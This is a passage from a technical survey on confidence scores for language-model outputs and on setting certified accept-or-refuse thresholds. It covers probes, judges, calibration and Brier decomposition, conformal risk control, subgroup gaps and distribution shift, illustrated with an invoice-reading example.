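Here **h** is the hidden state, **w** and *b* are the fitted weights, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. To fit the weights, a developer has to grade many of the model's answers. After that, running the probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes its hidden states anyway. But the probe needs access to those hidden states, which rules out most commercial models.

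Reading the hidden state seems to work better after the model has answered than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes had a lower calibration error after the solution than before it in most layers. These probes beat stated confidence in all three domains tested, though only modestly in maths.

A probe may learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong without learning anything about the particular answer. Ghosh and colleagues tested probes that predicted, from a model's activations before it answered, whether its repeated answers would disagree, which is slightly different from predicting errors. They compared these probes with a simple classifier that used only the words in the question. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe did no better than this classifier at the first layer where the probe became informative. A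 gate that uses such a probe might flag handwritten invoices as risky without being able to tell which ones the model has misread.

### Judges and text-only predictors

The last group of signals comes from outside the model. A judge is a language model called separately to read the question and answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. This takes about as much compute as generating another short answer. A judge that uses the same model has the same weaknesses as the model that answered, while a different model has weaknesses of its own.

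A text-only predictor is an alternative that takes less compute. A small language model converts the source document, the question and the answer into lists of numbers, and a classifier trained on graded answers predicts whether the answer is right. It needs graded examples, as a probe does, but unlike a probe it works with closed models because it uses only the input and output text.

Probes may also work on closed models, though this takes an extra pass through an open model. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations in five open models' answers. When they ran one model's text through another and used the second model's probe, AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe judged its own model's text.

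### Why good calibration is not enough

Researchers often judge a confidence score by its calibration. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts outputs into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and its accuracy. A low calibration error doesn't mean a gate can use the score to separate right outputs from wrong ones. In the earlier example of unpredictable errors, the score of 0.9 for every invoice would have a calibration error of zero.

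The Brier score shows what such a score lacks. It is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In 1973 Murphy, who worked on weather forecasting, showed how to split it into three parts. Put all outputs with the same score into one group. Let *w* be the group's share of all outputs, *s* its score and *a* its accuracy, and let *A* be the accuracy over all outputs. Then

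Brier score = Σ *w*(*s* − *a*)² − Σ *w*(*a* − *A*)² + *A*(1 − *A*)

The first term is the reliability error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated score. The second is the resolution, which measures how much accuracy differs between groups. It is subtracted because more resolution is better. The last term depends only on how often the model is right.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 invoices and gets 800 right. A confidence score that assigns every invoice 0.8, the base rate, has zero reliability error because 80% of the outputs are right. It also has zero resolution because every invoice falls in the same group. Its Brier score is 0.16. A gate that applies a threshold to this score can only accept all the invoices or none.

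Another score gives 0.7 to half of the invoices, of which 96% are right, and 0.4 to the other half, of which 64% are right. It is badly calibrated. Its reliability error of 0.063 and resolution of 0.026 give it a Brier score of 0.197, which is worse than the constant's. But a gate that accepts only the 0.7 group delivers 500 totals at 96% accuracy, which no gate can do with the constant score.

The bad calibration is also easy to fix. If a developer replaces 0.7 with 0.96 and 0.4 with 0.64, the reliability error falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.134. The invoices stay in the same order, so the gate still accepts the same 500. Rescaling can't make the constant score separate right answers from wrong ones, because all 1,000 invoices would still have the same score.

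(Resolution has a blind spot of its own. It would be just as high for a score that ranked the two halves the wrong way round, so it is worth checking AUROC as well.)

Ghosh and colleagues compared three confidence signals on the same 842 questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly. After a calibration step, stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among ten samples. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so it was often little more than an estimate of average accuracy.

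### A test on 10,705 answers

Alves and Vermeersch ran the most direct test of these signals as gates. They used a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and left its weights unchanged. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase in a given passage, so the task is fairly similar to reading a total off an invoice. The model answered 10,705 validation questions, and an automatic check against reference answers marked 81% of its answers correct.

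Their probe reads the last layer's hidden state at the answer's last token. It has 2,305 parameters, and fitting them on graded answers to 88,086 other questions took under two minutes once the model had produced the answers. They compared it with token log-probability, three text-only predictors, a confidence number the model wrote alongside its answer, and a separate call in which the same model judged the answer. They also included Laya, an open model built to return a probability for a yes-or-no question without writing any text. The three text-only predictors ranked answers about equally well, so the table includes only the one with the highest coverage at 95% accuracy. The last three columns give the share of answers each gate could accept while keeping their accuracy at or above the level for that column.

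| Signal | AUROC | Reliability error | Resolution | Coverage at 90% | Coverage at 95% | Coverage at 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Token log-probability | 0.80 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Text-only predictor | 0.80 | 0.095 | 0.06 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Laya | 0.74 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
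| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The probe and the text-only predictor have the worst reliability error of the six signals. Both were underconfident, partly because their training gave less weight to right answers. When Alves and Vermeersch rescaled every score with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits two numbers, the probe's expected calibration error fell from 0.22 to 0.006 and its Brier score fell from 0.16 to 0.09, the best of the six. The Brier score for stated confidence stayed at 0.15, because stated confidence was already well calibrated and held little information about which answers were right.

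At the 95% target, the probe's gate would accept 621 of every 1,000 answers and send 379 to a reviewer. About 31 of the accepted answers would be wrong. In the review queue, 43% of the answers are wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. By the catch-rate formula, the gate stops about 84% of the model's errors but also withholds about 27% of its right answers.

The text-only predictor's gate has the same 5% selective risk and an even higher catch rate, about 94%. It achieves this by refusing more than three-quarters of the answers, including 73% of the right ones. Only 24% of the answers it sends to review are wrong, barely more than a reviewer would find by picking answers at random.

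Alves and Vermeersch chose each threshold on the same answers they used to measure its coverage, which can make a gate look better than it is. To check, they chose thresholds on nine-tenths of the answers and tested them on the rest. The probe's coverage at 95% accuracy hardly changed, at 61.9%. But one of the text-only predictors, with a threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2% on the held-out answers, so its error rate was nearly twice the intended rate.

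### Similar AUROC, very different gates

Token log-probability has an AUROC only 0.08 below the probe's, but at 95% accuracy it covers a quarter as many answers. Even scores with the same AUROC can differ a lot in coverage. All three text-only predictors had an AUROC of 0.80, but their coverage at 95% accuracy ranged from 9.0% to 22.7%.

The reason is that AUROC counts every pair of a right and a wrong answer equally, wherever the pair falls in the ranking, while a strict target depends on the errors near the top. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two scores each sort them into a high group and a low group:

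| | High group | Low group | AUROC | Coverage at 94% accuracy | Coverage at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | 60 right, 0 wrong | 20 right, 20 wrong | 0.875 | 60% | 60% |
| Score B | 80 right, 5 wrong | 0 right, 15 wrong | 0.875 | 85% | 0% |

Score B is better at finding bad answers, but its high group still contains five wrong ones, so the group is 94.1% accurate. That makes score B the better choice if 94% accuracy is enough, but useless if 95% is required. Confidently wrong answers cause the same problem for semantic entropy, because they rank at the very top and no threshold can remove them without removing everything else.

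A score with few distinct values allows few useful thresholds, because a threshold cannot separate answers that share a value. In the test by Alves and Vermeersch, stated confidence took just 8 different values over 10,705 answers, and the judge's score took 13, with most answers on a single value. Laya's AUROC is only slightly higher than the judge's, 0.74 against 0.72, but its scores vary continuously. At the 90% target, Laya could accept 57.3% of the answers, while the judge's gate could accept only 0.5%, the same share as at every other target.

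Agreement scores allow few choices of threshold. With five samples, the share that gives the most common answer can take at most five values. If the model is wrong on 8% of the questions where all five samples agree, even the strictest threshold gives only 92% accuracy, so no threshold on that score reaches 95%.

### Larger models and repeated sampling

The test covers only one small model, and a larger one might judge its own answers much better. SQuAD supplies 98.5% of the answers. The other 164 come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The judge did slightly better than the probe on those (0.66 against 0.62), but the difference means little with so few answers. The probe and the text-only predictors, unlike the other signals, were also trained on answers from the same datasets. On six datasets that none of them had trained on, the probe still ranked answers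 best but covered far fewer of them at 95%. Alves and Vermeersch left out sampling methods because they take too much compute.

Two other studies compared probes with semantic entropy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Obeso and colleagues also included token probability:

| Model | Study | Token probability | Semantic entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Phillips and colleagues | – | 0.88 | 0.81 |
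| Qwen3, 4B | Phillips and colleagues | – | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | Phillips and colleagues | – | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ministral, 8B | Phillips and colleagues | – | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Obeso and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Obeso and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

On the largest model, the probe is best by a wide margin. On the smaller ones, no method is consistently best. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, another score based on token probabilities, which measures how many continuations were plausible at each step, reached 0.94, beating the linear probe. The probe used by Phillips and colleagues read the hidden state before the model answered, whereas the one used by Obeso and colleagues read it at the tokens of the answer, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

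The probe's lead disappears on code but grows on longer texts. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.677 for a probe on Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.703 for token log-probability on the same attempts. On long factual answers from Llama 3.3, the linear probe of Obeso and colleagues detected invented details with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. They still judged their probes too unreliable for production use, because reducing errors meaningfully meant losing about half of the right answers.

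The small model seems least representative in its stated confidence. Wang and Zhang tested GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, on three sets of open-ended questions. Its stated confidence ranked answers better than semantic entropy over five samples on two sets (0.79 against 0.71 and 0.83 against 0.75) and slightly worse on the third. For Qwen3-4B, semantic entropy ranked answers better on all three.

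Reasoning models show a similar pattern. Del and colleagues tested three of them, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 17 tasks. Stated confidence from a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.71 in maths, 0.74 in science and engineering, and 0.69 in the humanities. Agreement between two samples had a lower AUROC in all three areas. When both signals used eight samples, agreement still had a lower AUROC on average, though it did better on some tasks, including law and competition maths. They suggest this may be partly because a reasoning model already tries and discards several solutions within one answer, so a second answer adds less new information.

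Earlier studies had also disagreed about whether stated confidence, token probability or agreement works best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the best signal can change with how researchers compare them, even when the answers are the same. So the ranking in the SQuAD test does not carry over in full. Probes usually beat stated confidence where researchers have compared the two, but whether they beat token probabilities or sampling depends on the model and the task. Outsiders usually can't run the comparison on the strongest commercial models because they have no access to the hidden states.

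Combining signals is safer than relying on one, because they tend to miss different errors. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that even token probabilities and entropy over possible answers capture different aspects of reliability. In the experiments by Phillips and colleagues, semantic entropy and the probe's scores were only moderately correlated, and a simple classifier that used both generally did better than either alone. The classifier also brought the gate on Ministral's biomedical answers closer to the strict error targets it had missed when using entropy alone.

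For reasoning models, combining signals can reduce the number of samples needed. Del and colleagues averaged stated confidence and agreement over two samples and got an AUROC of 0.84 in maths. With eight samples, stated confidence alone reached 0.81 and agreement alone 0.79. The two-sample combination also beat eight samples of either signal in the other two areas.

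## Setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee

A threshold tuned on a validation set (a sample of cases with known answers) partly fits random variation in that sample, so it can miss its target on new cases from the same source, as one of Alves and Vermeersch's thresholds did.

Suppose a developer wants at most 2% of accepted invoice totals to be wrong. At one threshold, the gate accepts 200 of the validation invoices, and the true error rate among accepted invoices is 3%. About six of the 200 should be wrong, but there is a 28% chance that four or fewer are, which would make the threshold seem to meet the target. The developer also tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes. Each threshold that is too loose can pass by luck, so trying more of them makes it more likely that the chosen one will miss the target on new invoices.

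A statistical guarantee requires a stricter test. The observed error rate must be low enough that a true rate above 2% would rarely produce it.

### Selection with guaranteed risk

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) turned this idea into an algorithm that works with any trained model and any confidence score. The developer supplies *m* graded examples not used in training, a target error rate, and δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee is false. Let *k* be log₂ *m*, rounded up.

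1. Sort the examples by confidence.
2. Put the threshold at the middle example, so that the gate accepts about half. Count the accepted answers, *n*, and the errors among them, *e*.
3. Find the error rate *b* at which a sample of *n* answers would contain *e* errors or fewer with a probability of only δ/*k*.
4. If *b* is below the target, loosen the threshold. Otherwise tighten it. Either way, move halfway into the range that is still open.
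5. After *k* rounds, output the last threshold together with its *b*.

Step 3 uses the binomial distribution, because each accepted answer from the same source is wrong with the same probability. The bound *b* solves

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/*k*, summed from *j* = 0 to *e*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* answers are wrong. The division by *k* pays for the repeated attempts. If each of *k* tests misleads with probability δ/*k*, the chance that any of them misleads is at most δ.

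With 1,000 graded invoices, *k* is 10, so a δ of 5% leaves 0.5% for each test. Suppose the gate accepts 600 invoices at one threshold and gets 6 wrong. The observed error rate is 1%, but *b* is 2.6%, so the threshold fails a 2% target. It would have passed if the developer had fixed that one threshold in advance, because *b* would have been just under 2%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using about 25,000 graded examples and a δ of 0.1%. They first counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. Under that rule, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 2% while a ResNet-50 network answered 59% of new photographs. When only the best guess counted, coverage at the same target fell to 26%.

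Their proof assumes that each tested threshold was fixed in advance, but the search chooses later thresholds based on earlier results. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the idea to question answering and avoids this problem. The developer lists *K* candidate thresholds before looking at any grades, tests each at δ/*K*, and keeps the loosest one that passes. If none passes, the procedure returns "NULL", meaning that this model and score could not be shown to meet the target. The paper's printed pseudocode instead tests every observed score at the full δ, which the theorem doesn't cover, so anyone who copies it loses the guarantee. *COIN* (2025) uses the same binomial bound and also keeps the loosest threshold that meets the target.

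### 299 answers without an error

Certifying with 95% confidence that a gate's error rate is at most 1% takes at least 299 accepted answers, all of them correct. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance that *n* accepted answers are all correct is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% when *n* exceeds ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1. If the sample contains one error, certification takes 473 accepted answers, and with two errors it takes 628.

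These figures apply when the developer tests one threshold, chosen beforehand. If the developer tests ten candidate thresholds, each at a tenth of δ, even a sample with no errors must contain 528 accepted answers. Refused cases don't count towards the total, so if a gate accepts 30% of invoices, the developer needs about 1,000 graded invoices to get 299 accepted ones.

A gate can also fail the test when its true error rate is below the permitted rate. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, the chance of 299 right answers in a row is 22%, and at 0.1% it is still only 74%. A developer who wants a good chance of passing needs either a much better gate or a much larger sample.

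The number of answers needed also depends on the formula. Dong and Shinnou give a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use the fact that errors vary less when they are rare. With 299 answers and no errors, this bound guarantees an error rate of no more than about 7%. Lowering that to 1% would take nearly 15,000 answers without an error.

The guarantee depends on how answers are graded. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) requires the developer to decide before calibration what counts as a correct answer and to keep that rule unchanged during evaluation. Otherwise, someone could make a failing gate pass by reclassifying a few of its errors as correct.

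### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, give a weaker guarantee that requires fewer graded examples. The guarantee holds for any model and doesn't assume a particular distribution of the data. Researchers have used these methods to make a robot ask for help, for instance. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended them from one kind of error to any bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious.

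The developer calibrates a single number, λ, which for a gate is the confidence threshold. If *B* is the largest possible loss on one case and α is the target, the method picks the smallest λ for which

(total loss on the *n* graded examples + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Adding *B* assigns the next, unseen case the largest possible loss. The method guarantees that the expected loss on that case is at most α.

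The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that the graded cases and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are invoices from a single pile that someone shuffles before choosing which to grade. If the developer could see all *n* + 1 cases and chose the smallest λ that kept their average loss at or below α, the expected loss on the last case would also be at most α, because each case was equally likely to arrive last. The real threshold is at least as cautious as this hypothetical one because the developer assumed the worst about the missing case, so its loss can't be higher.

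*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) used this method to decide when Google's Gemini Pro should decline a question. The model gave one answer and then sampled ten more, and the confidence score measured how many of the ten agreed with the first. The loss was 1 for a delivered wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or a refusal. With 1,000 graded questions and a 5% target, the formula allows up to 49 errors, while plain tuning would allow 50.

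The correction matters more in small samples. One test used questions about when someone could have visited a place, with a target error rate of 10%. Plain tuning on ten examples, using the answer's log-probability as the score, led to wrong answers on 11.0% of test questions on average. With 15 examples and an agreement score, the conformal threshold kept errors to 4.0% but led to refusals on about half of the questions. With 3,200 examples, 11.7% of questions were refused and 8.2% were answered wrongly.

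For a 1% target, 99 graded cases with no delivered errors are enough, compared with the 299 accepted answers above. But the guarantee holds only on average over both the new case and the calibration sample, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states. If half of all calibration samples led to gates with a 3% loss and the other half to gates with a 7% loss, the method would meet a 5% target, but a developer could not tell which gate they had. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target of missing at most 10% of tumour pixels in images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee instead limits the share of calibration samples that lead to a gate above the target.

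Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also had trouble with grading, which they did by comparing answers automatically. On 100 of the questions about visiting times, a standard measure of word overlap graded 45 answers wrongly. Prompting the language model to compare the answers reduced this to 4. They calculated that the error rate measured with the model could still be up to 5 percentage points below the true rate, so a measured 5% might be a true 10%.

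### Errors among accepted answers or among all cases

The loss in conformal abstention counts wrong answers as a share of all cases, including refused ones. A gate that refuses everything therefore has a loss of zero. If a gate accepts totals from 100 of 1,000 invoices and 40 of those totals are wrong, the loss is 4%. That satisfies a 5% limit, even though 40% of the accepted totals are wrong.

A limit on errors among all cases is still useful for fail-stop design because, for a given model error rate, it sets a minimum share of errors that the gate must catch. If a model misreads 6% of invoices and the gate lets through errors on at most 1.5% of all invoices, the gate catches at least three-quarters of the errors. A limit on selective risk doesn't guarantee such a minimum, because a gate on an accurate model can meet the limit while catching few errors.

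Selective risk is harder to control because it can rise as the gate becomes stricter, as it did in the ten-answer example when the gate went from accepting six answers to accepting four. Conformal risk control needs a loss that never rises as the gate becomes stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues add that Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search may fail to find a threshold that meets the target, for the same reason. A developer should therefore check that the final *b* is below the target instead of assuming it.

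*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a version of the guarantee for selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers. It assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong accepted answer, 0 to a right accepted answer, and α to a refusal. The average loss is then at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. Refusing more cases can raise or lower this loss, so the guarantee needs a correction that depends on how much the chosen threshold would change if the developer removed one graded example.

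The correction may be small when the confidence score ranks answers reasonably well. On ImageNet, with 1,000 graded photographs and a target of 90% accuracy, Angelopoulos estimated it at 0.6 percentage points by resampling the graded examples. Accuracy was slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. A method that limits the chance of missing the target because of a bad calibration sample to 10% was much more conservative. Angelopoulos does not prove that resampling always works.

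### Certifying coverage as well

A certified gate may accept so few outputs that it is useless. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore certify three things together: selective risk below a limit, coverage above a floor, and a lower bound on net benefit, which is the value of accepted outputs minus the penalty for refusals.

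Their method splits the data into three parts. The first part trains the model and its confidence score. The developer uses the second part to choose the candidate thresholds, the risk limit and the coverage floor. The third part is reserved for a single round of certification, in which the algorithm computes all three bounds for every candidate, dividing δ among them. It then picks the candidate with the highest guaranteed benefit from those that satisfy both the risk limit and the coverage floor. If no candidate satisfies both, it returns "INFEASIBLE".

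The amount of data needed depends mostly on the coverage floor. With *m* candidates, the certification set must contain at least 32 ln(32*m*/δ) / floor examples. For 35 candidates and 95% confidence, that is about 640 examples for a coverage floor of 50% and about 32,000 for a floor of 1%. Meeting this minimum doesn't ensure that any candidate will pass. In a test on synthetic data, the algorithm returned "INFEASIBLE" in 330 of 480 runs, and none of the 150 gates it certified broke its limits.

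Yu and Liu's risk bound also accounts for how much the losses vary, which helps when accepted outputs are consistently good. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs in which the model labels every pixel, their bound certified 22 percentage points more coverage than one based on Hoeffding's inequality. The losses varied more on ADE20K, another image set, and the simpler Hoeffding bound did better there.

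### Individual answers, subgroups and other sources

All of these bounds limit an average, so an individual answer may be far less reliable than the certified rate suggests.

The same averaging can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose a gate accepts 800 printed invoices with 8 errors and 50 handwritten ones with 9. The overall selective risk is 2%, but 18% of the accepted handwritten invoices have wrong totals.

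Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that refusing more cases can widen such gaps. They tested five image and text datasets in which models tend to learn a shortcut. For instance, a model meant to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays may instead learn to detect the tube that doctors use to drain it. The model then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

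On all five datasets, average accuracy rose as the gate refused more inputs. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group, but from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell. The model's errors in that group were often its most confident answers, so a stricter threshold removed right answers faster than wrong ones.

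Jones and colleagues also compared each gate with a hypothetical one that let through the same numbers of right and wrong answers without regard to group. The real gates did substantially worse on the worst group. The gaps shrank when the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before adding a gate. Refusals then improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires group labels, which developers don't always have.

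A developer can instead certify each group separately, but each group needs its own 299 accepted answers with no errors for a 1% limit, or more after correcting for the number of groups. If handwritten invoices make up 1% of the total and the gate accepts half of them, a random sample would need about 60,000 graded invoices to include 299 accepted handwritten ones.

A certificate also applies only to inputs from the source that supplied the graded examples. If a company calibrates its gate on domestic invoices and then starts to receive foreign ones, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Dong and Shinnou's theorem assumes that the model and its sampling settings stay fixed, so the developer has to recalibrate the gate when a provider updates the model behind the invoice reader, even if the invoices still come from the same source.

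## When the inputs change

A change in the inputs, such as the arrival of foreign invoices, is called distribution shift. The model may misread a larger share of the foreign invoices than of the domestic ones. Its confidence scores may also all rise or fall, or become worse at ranking correct readings above incorrect ones. These effects usually occur together, but they need different fixes.

### Accuracy, scale and ranking

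Suppose the model misreads more of the foreign invoices, but the score separates right readings from wrong ones as well as before. The gate then accepts the same share of the right answers and the same share of the wrong ones. Since there are more wrong answers, they make up more of what it accepts. A stricter threshold can bring the error rate back to its target, at a lower coverage. Recalibration works too, and here it takes only one correction:

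new odds = old odds × (overall odds of a right answer now / overall odds before)

If accuracy falls from 81% to 65%, the overall odds of a correct answer fall from 4.3 to 1.9, and a score that used to mean a 95% chance of being correct now means 89%. Neither repair recovers the lost coverage, because that would take a better model.

A change of scale is easier to fix because the answers stay in the same order. If every score drops by 0.1, a gate with a fixed threshold refuses invoices it should accept. If every score rises, it lets more errors through. A new threshold fixes either problem completely. So does recalibration, which is the better choice if the gate follows Chow's rule.

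When the ranking gets worse, neither repair is enough, because neither changes the order of the answers. A probe may have learned that amounts from a line labelled "Total" are usually right, which doesn't help with invoices that label the line differently. Wrong readings with high scores then mix with the right ones. The developer has to use a different score or refit the old one on graded foreign invoices.

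### Familiar and unfamiliar questions in one stream

A change in the scale of confidence scores becomes a ranking problem if it affects only some of the inputs. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) showed this in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* with BERT, an early language model. They trained it on SQuAD, then tested it on equal mixes of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but only 40 to 50% on most of the other datasets.

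An answer with a score of 0.6 was right about 80% of the time if the question came from SQuAD and 45% of the time if it didn't. A threshold of 0.6 therefore accepts some answers to non-SQuAD questions that are more likely wrong than right, but a higher threshold rejects SQuAD answers that are usually right.

Kamath and colleagues added a small classifier that uses the passage length, the answer length and the five highest answer probabilities to predict whether an answer is right. They trained it on graded answers from SQuAD and a second dataset, which was never the unfamiliar dataset used in the test. At 80% accuracy, coverage rose from 48.2% with the raw score to 56.1% with the classifier. Training the classifier on SQuAD alone gave 53.7%, and a perfect ordering of the answers would have given 74.9%.

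A developer doesn't have to foresee the exact shift, although the gains were larger when the second dataset resembled the unfamiliar one. Unlike ordinary recalibration, the classifier can change how answers rank by confidence, partly because passage length is a clue to a question's source. When all the test questions came from one source, the classifier had almost no advantage over the raw score.

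### The probe on six unseen datasets

Alves and Vermeersch fitted their probe almost entirely on SQuAD, then ran it without refitting on 8,724 questions from six other datasets with the same format, a passage and a question about it. The model got 65% of these questions right, down from 81%, and the probe's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%.

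The lower accuracy of the model could explain almost all of that last drop. On the original questions, the gate accepted 76.1% of the right answers and 17.9% of the wrong ones. If those rates had stayed the same while only 65% of answers were right, the accuracy of accepted answers would have been

(0.65 × 0.761) / (0.65 × 0.761 + 0.35 × 0.179) = 0.89

This calculation does not come from Alves and Vermeersch, who write that their data do not separate the effects.

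However, the gate accepted only 63% of the right answers on the new datasets and, judging from the published figures, about 16% of the wrong ones. On the original questions, a gate that accepted 16% of the wrong answers also accepted 73% of the right ones. The weaker ranking therefore mainly increases the number of right answers the gate rejects.

Coverage fell far more than accuracy. Even if the threshold is reset using the new answers, which is the best case, the probe could accept only 20.7% of them at 95% accuracy, down from 62.1%. That would roughly double the number of cases for review.

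Most of this loss would have happened even if the score had still ranked right answers above wrong ones as well as before. The original threshold for 97% accuracy accepted about 46% of the right answers and 6% of the wrong ones. If only 65% of answers are right, the same rates give 32% coverage at 93% accuracy, and a 95% target would lower coverage further. No other score in the comparison gave more than 0.4% coverage on the new answers at that target.

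The datasets differed a lot from one another:

| Questions | Model accuracy | Probe AUROC | Right answers accepted at 0.5 | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 0.88 | 76% | 95% |
| RelationExtraction | 82% | 0.90 | 94% | 94% |
| TextbookQA | 62% | 0.82 | 21% | 89% |
| DROP | 50% | 0.76 | 48% | 75% |

On TextbookQA, the probe still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, but its scores were so low that the gate withheld about four in five right answers. A lower threshold would help. On DROP, the model was wrong half the time, and the probe was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On RelationExtraction, the gate needed almost no adjustment.

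### Probes moved between tasks

Probes can do much worse when the task itself changes. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes on two models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. They scored each probe on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is a random one.

On short answers from Llama 3.1, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.63 when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. It scored 0.46 when trained on a range of other datasets, including some for the same task, and 0.35 when trained only on other tasks. The probability of the whole answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57. On long answers, the same probe fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less, and the answer's probability was no better than chance.

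The hidden states still contain information about correctness after the inputs change. Linear probes worked well again when Stacey and colleagues fitted them on the new data, so the relationship between the hidden states and correctness changes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for different tasks had little in common, and that even mixtures of several probes did not generalise reliably.

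This seems to conflict with the six-dataset test, where the probe beat token probability on every dataset. The most likely reason is that those datasets shared SQuAD's format and prompt. The training sets also differed in size, with about 75,000 answers for Alves and Vermeersch and 1,800 for Stacey and colleagues, but doubling or quadrupling the smaller set made little difference. A probe fitted on invoices might therefore work on receipts, but a developer would need to test it on contract summaries before relying on it there.

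Some design choices, such as which layer to probe, matter only after the inputs shift. Probes on the middle and last layers did about equally well on familiar data, but the last-layer probe dropped below chance in some transfers to new data. A developer who tests only on familiar data would have no reason to prefer the middle layer.

### Certified thresholds after a shift

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to certified thresholds when the inputs change. Their models, versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, choose from a fixed list of options, as a program that sorts customer requests would. They certified each threshold for an error rate of at most 10%, with 90% confidence, then tried it in nine changed settings with three training runs each, for 27 tests in total.

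When the score was the probability of the chosen option, the error rate exceeded 10% in 15 of the 27 tests for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one. A learned score that also used the gap to the runner-up and the number of options reduced these counts to 5 and 3. With unchanged inputs, such a certificate should fail at most about one time in ten, or roughly three times in 27. A good score can therefore keep a gate's error rate close to its target after many shifts, but this was observed in nine settings and is no longer guaranteed.

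No threshold could have worked for the smaller model on two of the datasets, bank customers' requests and financial tweets. Even among the 5% of decisions it was most confident in, 30 to 60% were wrong.

### Fresh labels

With graded examples from the new source, the developer can refit the score, recalibrate it and choose a new threshold. But a threshold certified on a small sample can easily miss its error target. Saeed and colleagues further trained their models on new kinds of data, then certified a separate threshold for each kind with 160 graded examples. In the run they report for the smaller model, this worked well on one set of customer requests, where the gate accepted 44.5% of cases and 4.5% of those were wrong. On the financial tweets, it accepted 1.2% of cases, and 40% of those were wrong. On the original tasks, the error rate reached 11.6%, above the 10% target.

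### Detectors of unfamiliar input

A detector flags unfamiliar inputs without needing labels, typically by measuring how far each input lies from the calibration examples. Refusing everything it flags would discard many correct answers, since Kamath and colleagues' model was still right on 40 to 50% of the examples in most unfamiliar datasets.

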